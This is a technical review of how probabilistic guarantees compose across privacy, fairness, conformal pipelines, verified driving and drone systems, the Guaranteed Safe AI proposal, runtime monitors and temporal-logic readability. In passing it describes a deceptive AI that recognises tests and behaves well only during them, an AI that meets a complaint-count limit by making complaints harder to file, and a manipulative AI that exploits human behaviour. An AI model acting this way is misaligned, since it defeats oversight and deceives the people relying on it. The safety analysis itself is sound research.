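The table compares the two theorems for analyses with εⱼ = 0.1.

| Number of analyses | Basic bound on ε | Advanced bound on ε (δ = one in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 21.6 |

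The advanced bound is better for 31 or more analyses. For 100, it lowers the largest ratio from about 22,000 to about 316, which is still weak protection. If the analyses have their own δ values, those also add, like the failure rates in a union bound. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) states the basic rule for k analyses as (kε, kδ).

### Fair parts can make an unfair whole

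In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) ask whether fairness composes in the same way. They use a probabilistic version of individual fairness, in which similar people must have similar chances. For each task, a distance D(u, v) measures how much two people u and v differ in what matters for that task. A classifier that outputs "yes" for u with probability p_u is fair if |p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v) for every two people.

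In their main example, an employer and a seller of household goods compete for one advertising slot. Suppose Ann and Beth are equally qualified for the job, so their distance for that task is 0. The employer bids for each with probability 0.8. Ann shops more, so the seller bids for Ann with probability 0.5 and for Beth with probability 0.1. If their distance for shopping is at least 0.4, both advertisers are fair. But if the seller's bid wins whenever both bid, Ann sees the job advertisement with probability (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.40 and Beth with probability (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.72.

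A better rule for choosing between bids won't fix this in general. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with non-trivial distances, and any such rule, there are fair classifiers that become unfair when combined. They also cite a field study in which a job advertisement meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly, because other advertisers competed harder for some groups.

One can still bound the damage. Let p be the seller's bidding probability and p′ the employer's. If they bid independently, the gap in the job advertisement equals

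(1 − p_u)(p′_u − p′_v) + p′_v(p_v − p_u),

which is at most D′(u, v) + D(u, v), the sum of the two permitted distances. In that sense unfairness adds up just as privacy loss does. But the sum includes the distance for shopping, and how much somebody shops has no bearing on whether they should see a job advertisement.

Even when all the classifiers perform the same task, gaps can grow. If two colleges each independently accept one applicant with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.1, the applicants' chances of at least one offer are 0.36 and 0.19. Each college is fair if a gap of 10 percentage points is allowed, but the combined gap is 17. Dwork and Ilvento argue that the relevant fairness here is in getting into some college, which no single college can check.

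Their repair for the advertising slot, RandomizeThenClassify, picks one of the tasks at random, with the same probabilities for everyone, and then runs only that task's classifier. If each of the two tasks is picked half the time, both women have a 40 per cent chance of seeing the job advertisement. The platform loses some revenue because the slot stays empty more often. Ann's chance of seeing any advertisement falls from 90 to 65 per cent.

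### What a guarantee must hold for

Privacy and fairness compose differently because only the privacy guarantee accounts for the influence of other parts of the system. The questions in a private analysis may depend on the results of earlier analyses, but its guarantee holds for every dataset and every earlier output. The employer's fairness guarantee covers only the employer's bids, although the seller's bids also affect who sees the job advertisement. RandomizeThenClassify works because it removes the influence of the seller's bids.

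A probabilistic guarantee therefore composes if it holds in the worst case over everything the other components control, with its probability coming only from randomness they can't influence, such as fresh noise. Failure rates from tests and conformal coverage don't meet this condition, because upstream components control the inputs.

Randomized smoothing does meet it, because its 1 in 1,000 limit on false certificates holds for any image, including one that the rain remover has altered. Over an approach with 200 frames, the union bound limits the chance of at least one false certificate to at most 20 per cent. Reducing that limit to 0.1 per cent requires an error rate of 5 in a million per frame. With 100,000 noisy copies, this stricter rate lowers the largest possible radius only from about 3.8σ to 3.7σ, because the radius depends on the logarithm of the error rate.

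An ordinary network usually cannot meet the guarantee on every input. A contract can make this easier by limiting what the upstream component may output. If the rain remover always outputs images from some set, the distance network has to meet its 99 per cent guarantee only for each image in that set. But the set is still hard to describe, and a network with fixed weights either works or fails on each image, so it would have to work on all of them.

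### Calibrating a whole pipeline

The alternative is to measure the pipeline as a unit. For agents that retrieve documents and call tools, *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) treats each complete trajectory as one data point for calibration. Each action may depend on what the agent saw earlier in the trajectory, because the guarantee requires only that whole trajectories be exchangeable with future ones. The guarantee holds for the pipeline as calibrated, so developers can't reuse it for a new pipeline that shares some of the same parts.

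*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) also calibrates jointly, but produces a prediction set for every stage. Each stage has a score, and all the scores stay below a threshold exactly when the highest one does. Ordinary conformal prediction on the highest score therefore covers all stages together. Kotte tested this on a pipeline that finds names in news text, links them to database entries and classifies them. With a target of 90 per cent, calibrating each stage separately at 90 per cent gave 86.5 per cent coverage for the whole pipeline. Using the union bound to divide the permitted miss rate by three gave 93.4 per cent, and joint calibration gave 96.4 per cent. With six simulated stages, separate calibration gave 53 per cent coverage, as expected if misses at different stages are independent (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

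The 96.4 per cent is strange because Kotte also states that joint calibration should exceed its target by at most about 0.1 points. Such a bound requires scores without ties, but there were probably many ties, since the method chose the same threshold on all five splits of the data. The scores also depend only on how confident each stage is in its own answer, so "covered" in this experiment means that every stage was confident enough, whether or not its answer was right.

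Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling*, keep the stages separate but measure how they interact. In one of their examples, the first model predicts the demand for new cars from the price of computer chips, and the second predicts the price of used cars from that demand. R₂ is the error in the used-car price when the second model receives the true demand, and ΔR₁ is the change in the size of that error when the model receives the predicted demand instead. The total error is at most ΔR₁ + R₂. If calibration gives a limit for each term, and ΔR₁ exceeds its limit with probability at most c and R₂ with probability at most d, then the total error is within the sum of the limits with probability at least 1 − c − d.

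This is the union bound again, but without the mismatch, because ΔR₁ measures the effect of the first model's actual output on the second. ΔR₁ also helps developers diagnose problems. It usually grows if chip prices start to behave differently, so they know to retrain the first model. The method needs calibration data that include the true demand as well as the final price, but many pipelines have no record of the true intermediate value.

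Li asked how loose the union bound is when developers can no longer calibrate the stages together, for instance because the stages come from different suppliers. The network-security agent had two steps, each with a permitted miss rate of 5 per cent, so the union bound for both was 10 per cent. The table gives averages over six models and two datasets.

| | Chance that at least one step misses |
|---|---|
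| Union bound | 10.0% |
| Bound from separate audits of each step and their overlap | 9.9% |
| Bound from a direct audit of the whole run | 8.6% |
| Observed | 7.3% |

For two steps, the union bound was less than 3 percentage points too high. Only part of that gap came from overlapping failures, since the steps also missed somewhat less often than their limits allowed. The steps' coverage varied around its average, and one of the 12 combinations missed slightly more than 10 per cent of the time.

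Improving on the union bound took a lot of data. With about 400 test samples on one dataset and 100 on the other, the direct audit gave an average bound of 12.4 per cent, worse than the union bound. The 8.6 per cent bound required about 3,500 and 1,400 samples. To prove that failures overlap, an audit must contain at least one run in which both steps fail. If such runs occur once in every 1,000, the audit needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of including one, as with single failures. On the dataset where failures hardly overlapped, even the larger audit did not bring the bound below 10 per cent for five of the six models.

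## System-level guarantees and the model of the world they rest on

Evidence that a whole car meets its requirement usually comes in different forms, such as a proof about the controller, simulation results for the perception system and a supplier's promise about the brakes. ScenicProver (Vin and colleagues, November 2025) combines such evidence into one bound on the probability that the car meets the requirement. It also produces an assurance case, an argument that traces the bound to every proof, test and assumption it depends on.

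The environment model is a program in Scenic, a language for describing random scenes. For the braking car, the program sets the weather, the width of the car in front and other details at random, and a simulator moves the scene forward step by step. All of ScenicProver's probabilities refer to runs that the program and the simulator generate.

### Proofs, tests and assumptions

For each contract, ScenicProver needs a lower bound p on the probability that the contract holds, and a confidence c in that bound. To get both from tests, the tool runs a fixed number of simulations and calculates the Clopper–Pearson bound, which works for any component, including a neural network. A proof in Lean gives p = 1 with certainty, but only for components written in a small, loop-free part of Scenic. The engineer can also assume a contract with a stated p and c, for example because the supplier has tested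 the part.

If two components satisfy their contracts with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, then by the union bound the pair satisfies the composed contract with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. Vin and colleagues multiply the confidences in the two bounds because they assume separate pieces of evidence are independent. This assumption makes almost no difference. For two bounds at 99.9 per cent confidence, multiplying gives 99.8001 per cent, and the union bound gives 99.8 per cent without assuming independence.

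Vin and colleagues also introduce an operation called the weak merge, which saves tests. It takes two contracts for the same component, (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), and returns one that assumes "A₁ or A₂" and guarantees "G₁ or G₂". If the two guarantees are the same, the "or" costs nothing. Suppose A₁ holds in a share a of all runs. The merged contract then holds with probability at least

a × p₁ + (1 − a) × p₂,

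where p₂ only has to cover the runs outside A₁. If the engineer has proved the first contract, p₁ is 1 and only the runs outside A₁ need testing. In practice the tool draws random scenes, counts each scene that satisfies A₁ as a pass, and simulates the rest. This saves time only if the starting scene shows whether A₁ holds, as it does for the weather.

### The braking car

In this version of the braking car, three sensors measure the distance to the car in front, and the perception system uses the median. The radar can overestimate when the car in front is narrow, and the laser can underestimate in rain or snow. The camera's measurement has a small random error. If the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 metres of the true distance, so is the median, because the median of three numbers never lies outside the range between any two of them.

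| Contract | Evidence | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Radar within 0.1 m if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide | assumed | 100% |
| Laser within 0.1 m if there is no rain or snow | assumed | 100% |
| Perception within 0.1 m in all other conditions | simulated | 93.34% |
| Speedometer exact | assumed | 100% |
| Controller brakes fully when the estimate is too low | proved | 100% |
| Full braking slows the car by a fixed amount per step | assumed | 99% |

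Another Lean proof shows that these contracts together keep the gap above 5 metres if the car starts from rest far enough back and neither car exceeds 5.4 m/s (about 19 km/h).

The radar and the laser both meet their conditions in 35 per cent of scenes, so Vin and colleagues could spend all 8 hours of simulation on the other 65 per cent. The bound for perception in all conditions was 95.59 per cent. With the brakes included, the bound for the car is 0.9559 + 0.99 − 1 = 94.59 per cent, at 99.8 per cent confidence. Without the sensor guarantees, 8 hours of simulation gave 0.9255 + 0.99 − 1 = 91.55 per cent. Vin and colleagues describe this baseline as testing the system as a monolith, but its simulations check only the perception contract, and it makes the same assumption about the brakes.

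The method can't account for the full improvement of 3 percentage points. Skipping simulations lets the tool cover more scenes per hour, which reduces the allowance for sampling error, but it shouldn't change the failure rate. In the baseline, perception failed in 220 of 3,594 valid simulations, or 6.1 per cent. In the run that skipped simulations, it failed in 197 of 3,643 simulations outside the sensors' rated conditions, or 5.4 per cent. About a third of scenes met the rated conditions. If perception never failed in those scenes, the baseline's overall failure rate should have been about 3.6 per cent, and the difference between that and 6.1 per cent is too large to be chance.

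The simulated sensors may sometimes fail to meet the guarantees that the argument assumes, in which case 94.59 per cent may be too high. The two runs may also have differed in some other way. If both runs had had the same failure rate, the extra scenes would have improved the bound by only about 0.2 points.

### The drone

The second example is a drone that flies along a wall in wind. It must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and move closer to either surface when it is far away. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors. Vin and colleagues assume both estimates are within 0.3 metres when reception is good and the horizontal wind is at most 6 m/s. They also assume the drone follows its commands closely in moderate wind. All these conditions hold in 53 per cent of scenes.

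Neither run found a failure, so the lower bound on the success rate at 99.9 per cent confidence depends only on the number of scenes. After 8 hours, the baseline had simulated 1,752 flights, which gives 0.001^(1/1,752) ≈ 99.61 per cent. The other run simulated 1,738 flights and used the proof to count another 1,980 scenes as passes, which gives 0.001^(1/3,718) ≈ 99.81 per cent. The proof roughly halved the upper bound on the failure rate, from 0.39 to 0.19 per cent.

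Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the braking car by hand, which took significant time. The AI coding agent Claude Code wrote the proofs for the similarly complex drone example in a few minutes. Nobody has to trust the agent, because ScenicProver generates the theorem statements from the contracts and Lean checks the proofs. But if an engineer writes the wrong contract, the agent will prove the wrong theorem.

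### From the simulator to the road

The drone's bound is sensitive to the sensor guarantees. If they fail in 1 of every 100 scenes within the rated conditions, and the drone hits the wall whenever they do, the failure rate rises by 0.53 percentage points. The true probability of success could then be as low as 99.28 per cent, which is below the baseline's bound.

Both bounds also apply only to the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. Neither example contains a network that processes camera images, because each simulated sensor adds an error to the true value. The examples therefore show how to combine evidence, but not how to get good evidence about such a network.

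If the simulated car meets the requirement with probability at least p, and the total variation distance between simulated and real traces is at most ρ, then the real car meets the requirement with probability at least p − ρ. But to measure ρ, an engineer would need an accurate description of real traffic, and could then use that description instead of the simulator's approximation.

Peper and colleagues address part of the gap by calculating a Bayesian probability that a model of perception also fits a new environment. But their theorem requires the model to fit in every state at once, and neither their median nor the lowest single-state probability measures the chance of that. They update each state separately, so if the model fits each of 100 states with probability 99 per cent, the lowest single-state probability is 99 per cent, but the probability that it fits all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰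 ≈ 37 per cent.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including Seshia and Wing, propose building advanced AI, including AI more intelligent than people, on arguments of this kind. They argue that testing such systems is not enough, because conditions will change after release and a deceptive system could recognize a test and behave well only during it.

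Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, a sound bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges to such a bound with enough computation. The verifier can check the AI itself or only its outputs, in which case the AI can remain a black box.

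Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 1: learned black-box simulator; 3: causal models that experts have audited; 4: models proved to be sound abstractions of physics | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
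| Safety specification | 0: none | 2: natural language that an AI interprets; 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logical formulas with learned concepts | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 2: standard tests; 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever; 9: sound bound on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof that people can read and check |

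They consider a verifier at levels 8 to 10 necessary for strong guarantees. On this scale, ScenicProver's requirements are at level 3 and its verifier is at about level 9, although its bounds hold only with a stated confidence. Its world model is harder to place, because people can read the Scenic program but the tool treats the simulator as a black box.

### Averaging over theories

Bengio, another of the authors, favours learning the world model from data. A single learned model can be confidently wrong in new situations, so this approach keeps many theories T and gives each a probability P(T | D) based on the data D. The probability that an action causes harm is then the average

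Σ P(T | D) × P(harm | action, T).

Suppose one theory has probability 90 per cent and predicts harm in 1 of 10,000 cases, a second has 9 per cent and predicts 1 in 1,000, and a third has 1 per cent and predicts 1 in 5. The average risk, weighted by probability, is about 0.22 per cent, and over nine tenths of it comes from the least likely theory. A program that overlooked the third theory would report a risk of 0.018 per cent, about a twelfth of that average.

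Nobody can list every theory, so the plan is to train a large neural network to sample theories with roughly the right probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the error to vanish as the network gets larger and trains for longer. This guarantee holds only in the limit, but to bound harm, an engineer needs to know the error when training stops. They suggest estimating it by further sampling, but samples are least informative about unlikely theories, which can dominate the result.

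The average also treats the probabilities of the theories as known. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to allow for Knightian uncertainty too, which is uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to. A fully cautious user would then use the theories' worst prediction, here 20 per cent, and would probably reject most useful actions.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

The largest attempt described here to put the proposal into practice is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in 2024 under Dalrymple. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that uses scientific world models and proofs to check other AI agents. One group of teams would build the mathematical tools, another would train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results to physical systems such as supply chains.

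In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the training part. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial AI had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped its planned second call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, though existing projects continue to their scheduled end.

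In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million once meant for training now funds tools that let many AI agents write and check formal proofs. Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, and the programme ends in 2027.

Cybersecurity is a sensible choice, because a program's behaviour has an exact mathematical description and the environment model mostly has to describe what an attacker can do. It also has a precedent in HACMS, an earlier American programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. But with its new focus, ARIA's programme will provide less evidence on whether anyone can model the physical and social world well enough, which is the most disputed part of the proposal.

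### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that a model of the world can be accurate enough to support system-level guarantees. One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Dickson argues that predicting whether an arbitrary new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Google researchers took years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the work produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

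A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that the proposal includes a much easier task, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list, which requires no model of the body, but it would not stop a dangerous virus that is not on the list. Dickson is responding to a more ambitious example in the same paper, a bound on the risk from any given sequence.

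Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably works in the model works in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is 98 per cent for a twenty-second approach with 200 steps, but under 3 per cent for an hour of driving at ten steps a second. The formula is useful for short tasks, but somebody still has to justify the value of ε.

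They also reply that an AI can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. This inference seems hasty, because a safety proof needs a model that covers every plan the AI might try, while an AI that wants to cause harm needs only one plan that works, and may find it with a model that no person can read.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing each person by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the AI to be safe for all of them. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by supporters of the proposal, asks how anyone could construct such a set. If the set is too small, it may exclude the behaviour a manipulative AI would exploit. If it allows people to do anything, someone might react to any answer by hurting themselves,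 so no chatbot can meet the requirement. The braking car had the same problem when its environment model let obstacles appear at any distance.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Even with a perfect world model, somebody has to define which outcomes are harmful. Dickson gives the example of misinformation, where a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this objection. They call "harm" a vague term with disputed cases, and note that a rule against an AI giving advice it believes is harmful would require a reliable way to find out what the AI believes.

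An easily measured substitute for harm can also fail once an AI optimizes for it. For example, if the specification limits the number of complaints, an AI could meet it by making complaints harder to file. Learning the specification from human choices is also difficult, because many sets of preferences can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data.

The proposal contains several partial remedies:

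- Engineers can state requirements for the whole system, as with the 5-metre rule, or limit the AI to tasks with clear rules.
- They can use a condition stricter than safety requires, such as that the AI has no incentive to influence the outside world.
- They can choose specifications that an AI can satisfy completely. Once the gap is above 5 metres, the rule gives the car no reason to do anything more extreme, whereas a reward without an upper limit always does.

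Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do. That is fair, but the other approaches usually offer weaker assurances. Errors in people's ratings make a chatbot trained on them worse, whereas a proof that a chatbot meets a faulty definition of harm may lead users to trust it more than they should.

Ammann's thesis suggests bounding the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This avoids blaming the system for harm it could not prevent, but the result depends on what "nothing" means. If it means that the braking car continues at the same speed, then braking late and hitting a pedestrian at 15 m/s instead of 20 counts as an improvement.

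### Do proofs about a model carry over to the world?

Dickson's most general objection is that proofs apply to symbols, and engineers can only estimate how well the symbols match the world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the Perseverance Mars lander's software for internal errors, but the tool didn't cover the landing itself, or even a fault in one of the computer's transistors. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50 to roughly 40 per cent.

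Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not model. They propose verifying the hardware too, starting with simple parts that reveal any tampering. This extends the model to a lower level of the system, but the lowest layer still rests on physical measurements.

Dickson also accuses supporters of promising zero failure rates. Martinez Suñe replies that the approach does not require a zero failure rate, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped reduce the rate to less than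 0.4 per cent per decade.

The bridge example is a better argument for using models than for calling the results guarantees. Besides modelling bridges, engineers inspect them, add large safety margins and learn from collapses. Dickson accepts that models can produce useful estimates. Similarly, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one of several methods but objects that many papers claim too much for it.

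The evidence so far supports Dickson's objection for complex physical and social systems. The ScenicProver examples are far simpler than the systems Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind, and even their bounds hold only for the simulator. The objection is weaker for software and narrow tasks, where a model can include nearly everything relevant. Dickson also expected AI progress to come too late to help much. That now looks wrong for writing proofs, which AI can do in minutes, but it may still be right for modeling people and their bodies, which also requires measurements.

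### Checking the assumptions at run time

A system can check some of its assumptions while it operates. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a runtime monitor, a program that compares current conditions with those in the world model. If the conditions no longer match, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of safety rules, such as stopping at the roadside.

A contract's guarantee applies only while its assumption holds, so it is useful to monitor the system and detect when the assumption fails. One critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* approves of monitoring but argues that a real guarantee would make it pointless, which would be true if the guarantee were unconditional.

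Suppose the assumptions behind a car's guarantee fail on 1 per cent of trips, the monitor detects this in time 90 per cent of the time, and the backup then succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The share of trips that leave the car unprotected falls from 1 per cent to 1% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.15 per cent. These rates need their own evidence, and the monitor will also stop some cars unnecessarily.

Monitoring can also replace a weak guarantee with a stronger one that applies less often. If ScenicProver's braking car drove only in dry weather behind wide cars, its bound would rise from 94.59 to 99 per cent, because the bound would have to allow only for brake failures. But the car could not drive in 65 per cent of the scenes, and the 99 per cent would still depend on the radar and the laser meeting their guarantees.

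Other assumptions are harder to check. The car can measure rain, but it cannot compare its distance estimate with the true distance. It can detect when sensors disagree, but not when they all have the same error. A warning may also come too late. If the proof assumes that pedestrians step out at least 20 metres ahead of the car and a child steps out at 8 metres, the monitor can detect the violation at once, but no backup can stop the car in time.

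An advanced AI that gives advice or sends messages may have no safe fallback once it has acted, so its outputs need checking before they take effect.

### Certificates for the steps around a language model

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies such checks to language models. The proofs cover only the calculations that other software performs on the model's output, and each certificate lists the assumptions it depends on. Koomullil does not try to prove that the output itself, such as a diagnosis or legal brief, is correct, because that would require a formal model of the world.

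One certificate covers answers based on retrieved documents. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and a second model judges whether the documents support or contradict each one. A program with Lean-checked rules then blocks the answer if the contradicted claims have too much total weight. In a test with inserted contradictions, the system caught all of them and blocked 6.4 per cent of good answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block at least 26.6 per cent of good answers to catch them all. Koomullil revised the test's hypotheses several times before the final run, so the result needs repeating on new data. The proof assumes that the models split and judge the claims correctly, and the system cannot detect a false claim that the documents support.

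Another certificate limits how much a small change in the input can affect a chain of steps. Let gⱼ be the most by which step j can magnify a change, and let mᵢ be the change in its input that step i can tolerate before its decision changes. The decisions all stay the same if the initial change is smaller than

B = min over i of mᵢ / (g₁ × g₂ × … × gᵢ₋₁).

If three steps each tolerate a change of 0.4 and double any change, B is 0.1, the smallest of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Each additional step of this kind halves B, so long chains have the same problem as the error bounds for chains of components. Koomullil has so far checked only the two-step case in Lean.

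A third certificate covers agents that act on a computer. The language model proposes an action, such as deleting a file, and a small program allows it only if Lean can check that the action's preconditions hold. In a test on a restricted file system, the program blocked 67 per cent of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, compared with 28 per cent for a list of forbidden text patterns. The program blocked no legitimate actions, but it missed its target of blocking 95 per cent of unsafe ones. The remaining third passed because they satisfied every precondition Koomullil had written, and the program's log showed which preconditions needed extending.

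## Interpretability as a goal of specification

Someone has to read a list of preconditions like Koomullil's to notice what is missing from it. As AI systems write more of the proofs, reading specifications may become the main part of verification that still needs people.

Interpretability can mean that people can read the specification, but the word has two other common uses. Wing calls a system interpretable if people can understand an explanation that justifies its output. Researchers who study the inside of networks use the word to mean knowing how a network computes its output. A system can have one kind without the others. For example, anyone can read the 5-metre rule, but it doesn't explain why the car braked just now or how its network estimates distance.

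### Can people read temporal logic?

Papers that learn temporal formulas from data often cite readability as an advantage. For example, *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) searches for formulas that describe how other road users can make a self-driving car crash. It states that signal temporal logic has a natural-language description that is "easily understood".

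Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable. Three cited human-subjects research to support this, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

They then ran a test with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 formulas in a simple game of capture the flag. Each formula limited the blue team's moves, and the participant had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win. If not, the participant had to say whether no plan could satisfy the formula or some plan satisfied it and lost.

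Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average. That is better than guessing among three answers, but half of the formulas were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent.

Participants did well on valid formulas but were usually wrong about formulas that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A verifier that worked this way would be unsound. These errors are dangerous because they lead people to approve specifications that permit failure.

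Each participant saw some formulas in symbols, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their scores. Those familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Among formulas of 17 to 49 symbols, length and nesting had no significant effect either. This casts some doubt on whether simplifying formulas makes them easier to interpret. *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2022), for instance, leaves out nested temporal operators partly for this purpose.

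### Practice, feedback and expertise

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more active study helps. Its 55 participants played a similar game with only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. One group only judged each formula. Two other groups had to draw three winning plans before answering "valid", or one losing plan before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program also checked whether each plan satisfied the formula.

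The groups scored 62 per cent without drawing, 66 per cent with drawing and 67 per cent with drawing and feedback. The differences were not significant, but drawing roughly doubled the time people took.

The exercise may have failed because three winning plans don't show that every plan wins. When a formula was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with plans that satisfied it. These participants understood the formula well enough to follow it but missed the losing plan. One participant used a better method, imagining a robot that was trying to get caught, which is roughly how a verifier looks for a counterexample.

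Both studies lasted a single session and involved many novices. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues also tested 24 people at or connected with a research symposium on temporal logic. They got 8 per cent of answers wrong when judging whether a trace satisfies a formula, 20 per cent when describing a formula in English, and 34 per cent when writing a formula for an English sentence. For students on an embedded-systems course, the figures were 20, 39 and 63 per cent. Some of the symposium questions concerned a finite-trace variant of the logic, which only 11 of the 24 said they knew well.

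One common mistake is to leave out "always". The formula "pedestrian ⇒ brake" looks like a rule for the whole drive, but without □ in front it applies only to the first step. Another mistake is to assume that x has to become false when y becomes true in "x U y", a question raised in *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tutor based on such errors. In fact x can stay true, so "brake U stopped" permits the car to release the brakes after stopping or to hold them forever. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the data of *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), an earlier study of these errors, and there too people found it harder to recognize a trace that violates a formula than one that satisfies it.

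Since people judge single traces more reliably than they read or write formulas, a program could ask them only about traces. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method in which a person labels traces and answers questions in plain language, and a program infers the formula. Suppose the program must choose between □(gap > 5) and □(car moving ⇒ gap > 5). It could show a trace in which a pedestrian walks up to a parked car and ask whether this is acceptable. The answer rules out one of the formulas without the person having to read either.

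The researchers have not yet tested this on people or allowed for wrong labels. A person with an independent 5 per cent chance of mislabelling each trace has a 64 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 20 traces.

Other work uses language models to write formulas and then helps people check them. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the model explain which part of the requirement each part of the formula expresses, and discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. The timeline seems safer because it comes from the formula itself, while a model that has misread the requirement may repeat the mistake in its explanation.

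*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned test, with no results yet, that uses five specifications, each written in two formal languages. An extra specification will contain a deliberately wrong clause to catch readers who answer from memory. This control is sensible because people readily approved invalid formulas in the earlier studies.

### Who has to read which specification

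The 45 per cent figure is good evidence against assuming that a specification is readable just because it is formal. It does not measure the error rate in industry, where engineers work in teams and know the system they are checking.

Interpretability matters more for some specifications than for others. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry argue that a perception component often doesn't need a specification that people can read. This seems right if engineers derive the component's specification from a requirement on the whole system. A verifier can prove that the derived constraint implies the 5-metre rule, so a mistake in the constraint would make the proof fail. For example, nobody needs to read the 301-state assumption that Păsăreanu and colleagues computed for the taxiing aircraft.

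The same reasoning doesn't work for the 5-metre rule or the assumptions about the road. Both are premises of the proof, so only a person can notice if they are wrong. If the system has a human operator, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry also want assumptions about the environment to be translatable into an explanation, so that the operator can learn why the system might not meet its requirement. A person also needs to read a specification mined from recordings, in case it permits tailgating.

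A regulator therefore has to read the requirement on the car, a fleet operator the conditions on weather and speed, and a supplier the contract for one part. These statements can be much shorter than the formulas in the capture-the-flag game, but short formulas can still mislead, as Badithela's crosswalk rules showed.

Some formulas are useful even if nobody reads them. Corso and Kochenderfer sampled traces that satisfied their learned formulas, which produced at least ten times as many crashes in a left-turn scenario as their baseline method. Engineers could use those crashes as test cases.

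### Explanations that meet a formal definition

An explanation can address a single decision, such as why a car braked. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) treats such explanations as answers to precise questions about a model f and an input x whose features are each 0 or 1.

A sufficient reason is a set S of features that fixes the output. If the features in S keep their values, the output stays the same whatever values the others take:

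f(x_S; z) = f(x) for all values z of the features outside S.

Suppose a car brakes if it detects an obstacle, unless the driver is pressing the accelerator and the obstacle is far away. The car detects a near obstacle while the driver is pressing the accelerator, so it brakes. The table shows how often the car would brake if we kept some of these facts fixed and gave the others every possible combination of values.

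| Fixed facts | Combinations in which the car brakes |
|---|---|
| none | 3 of 8 |
| obstacle detected | 3 of 4 |
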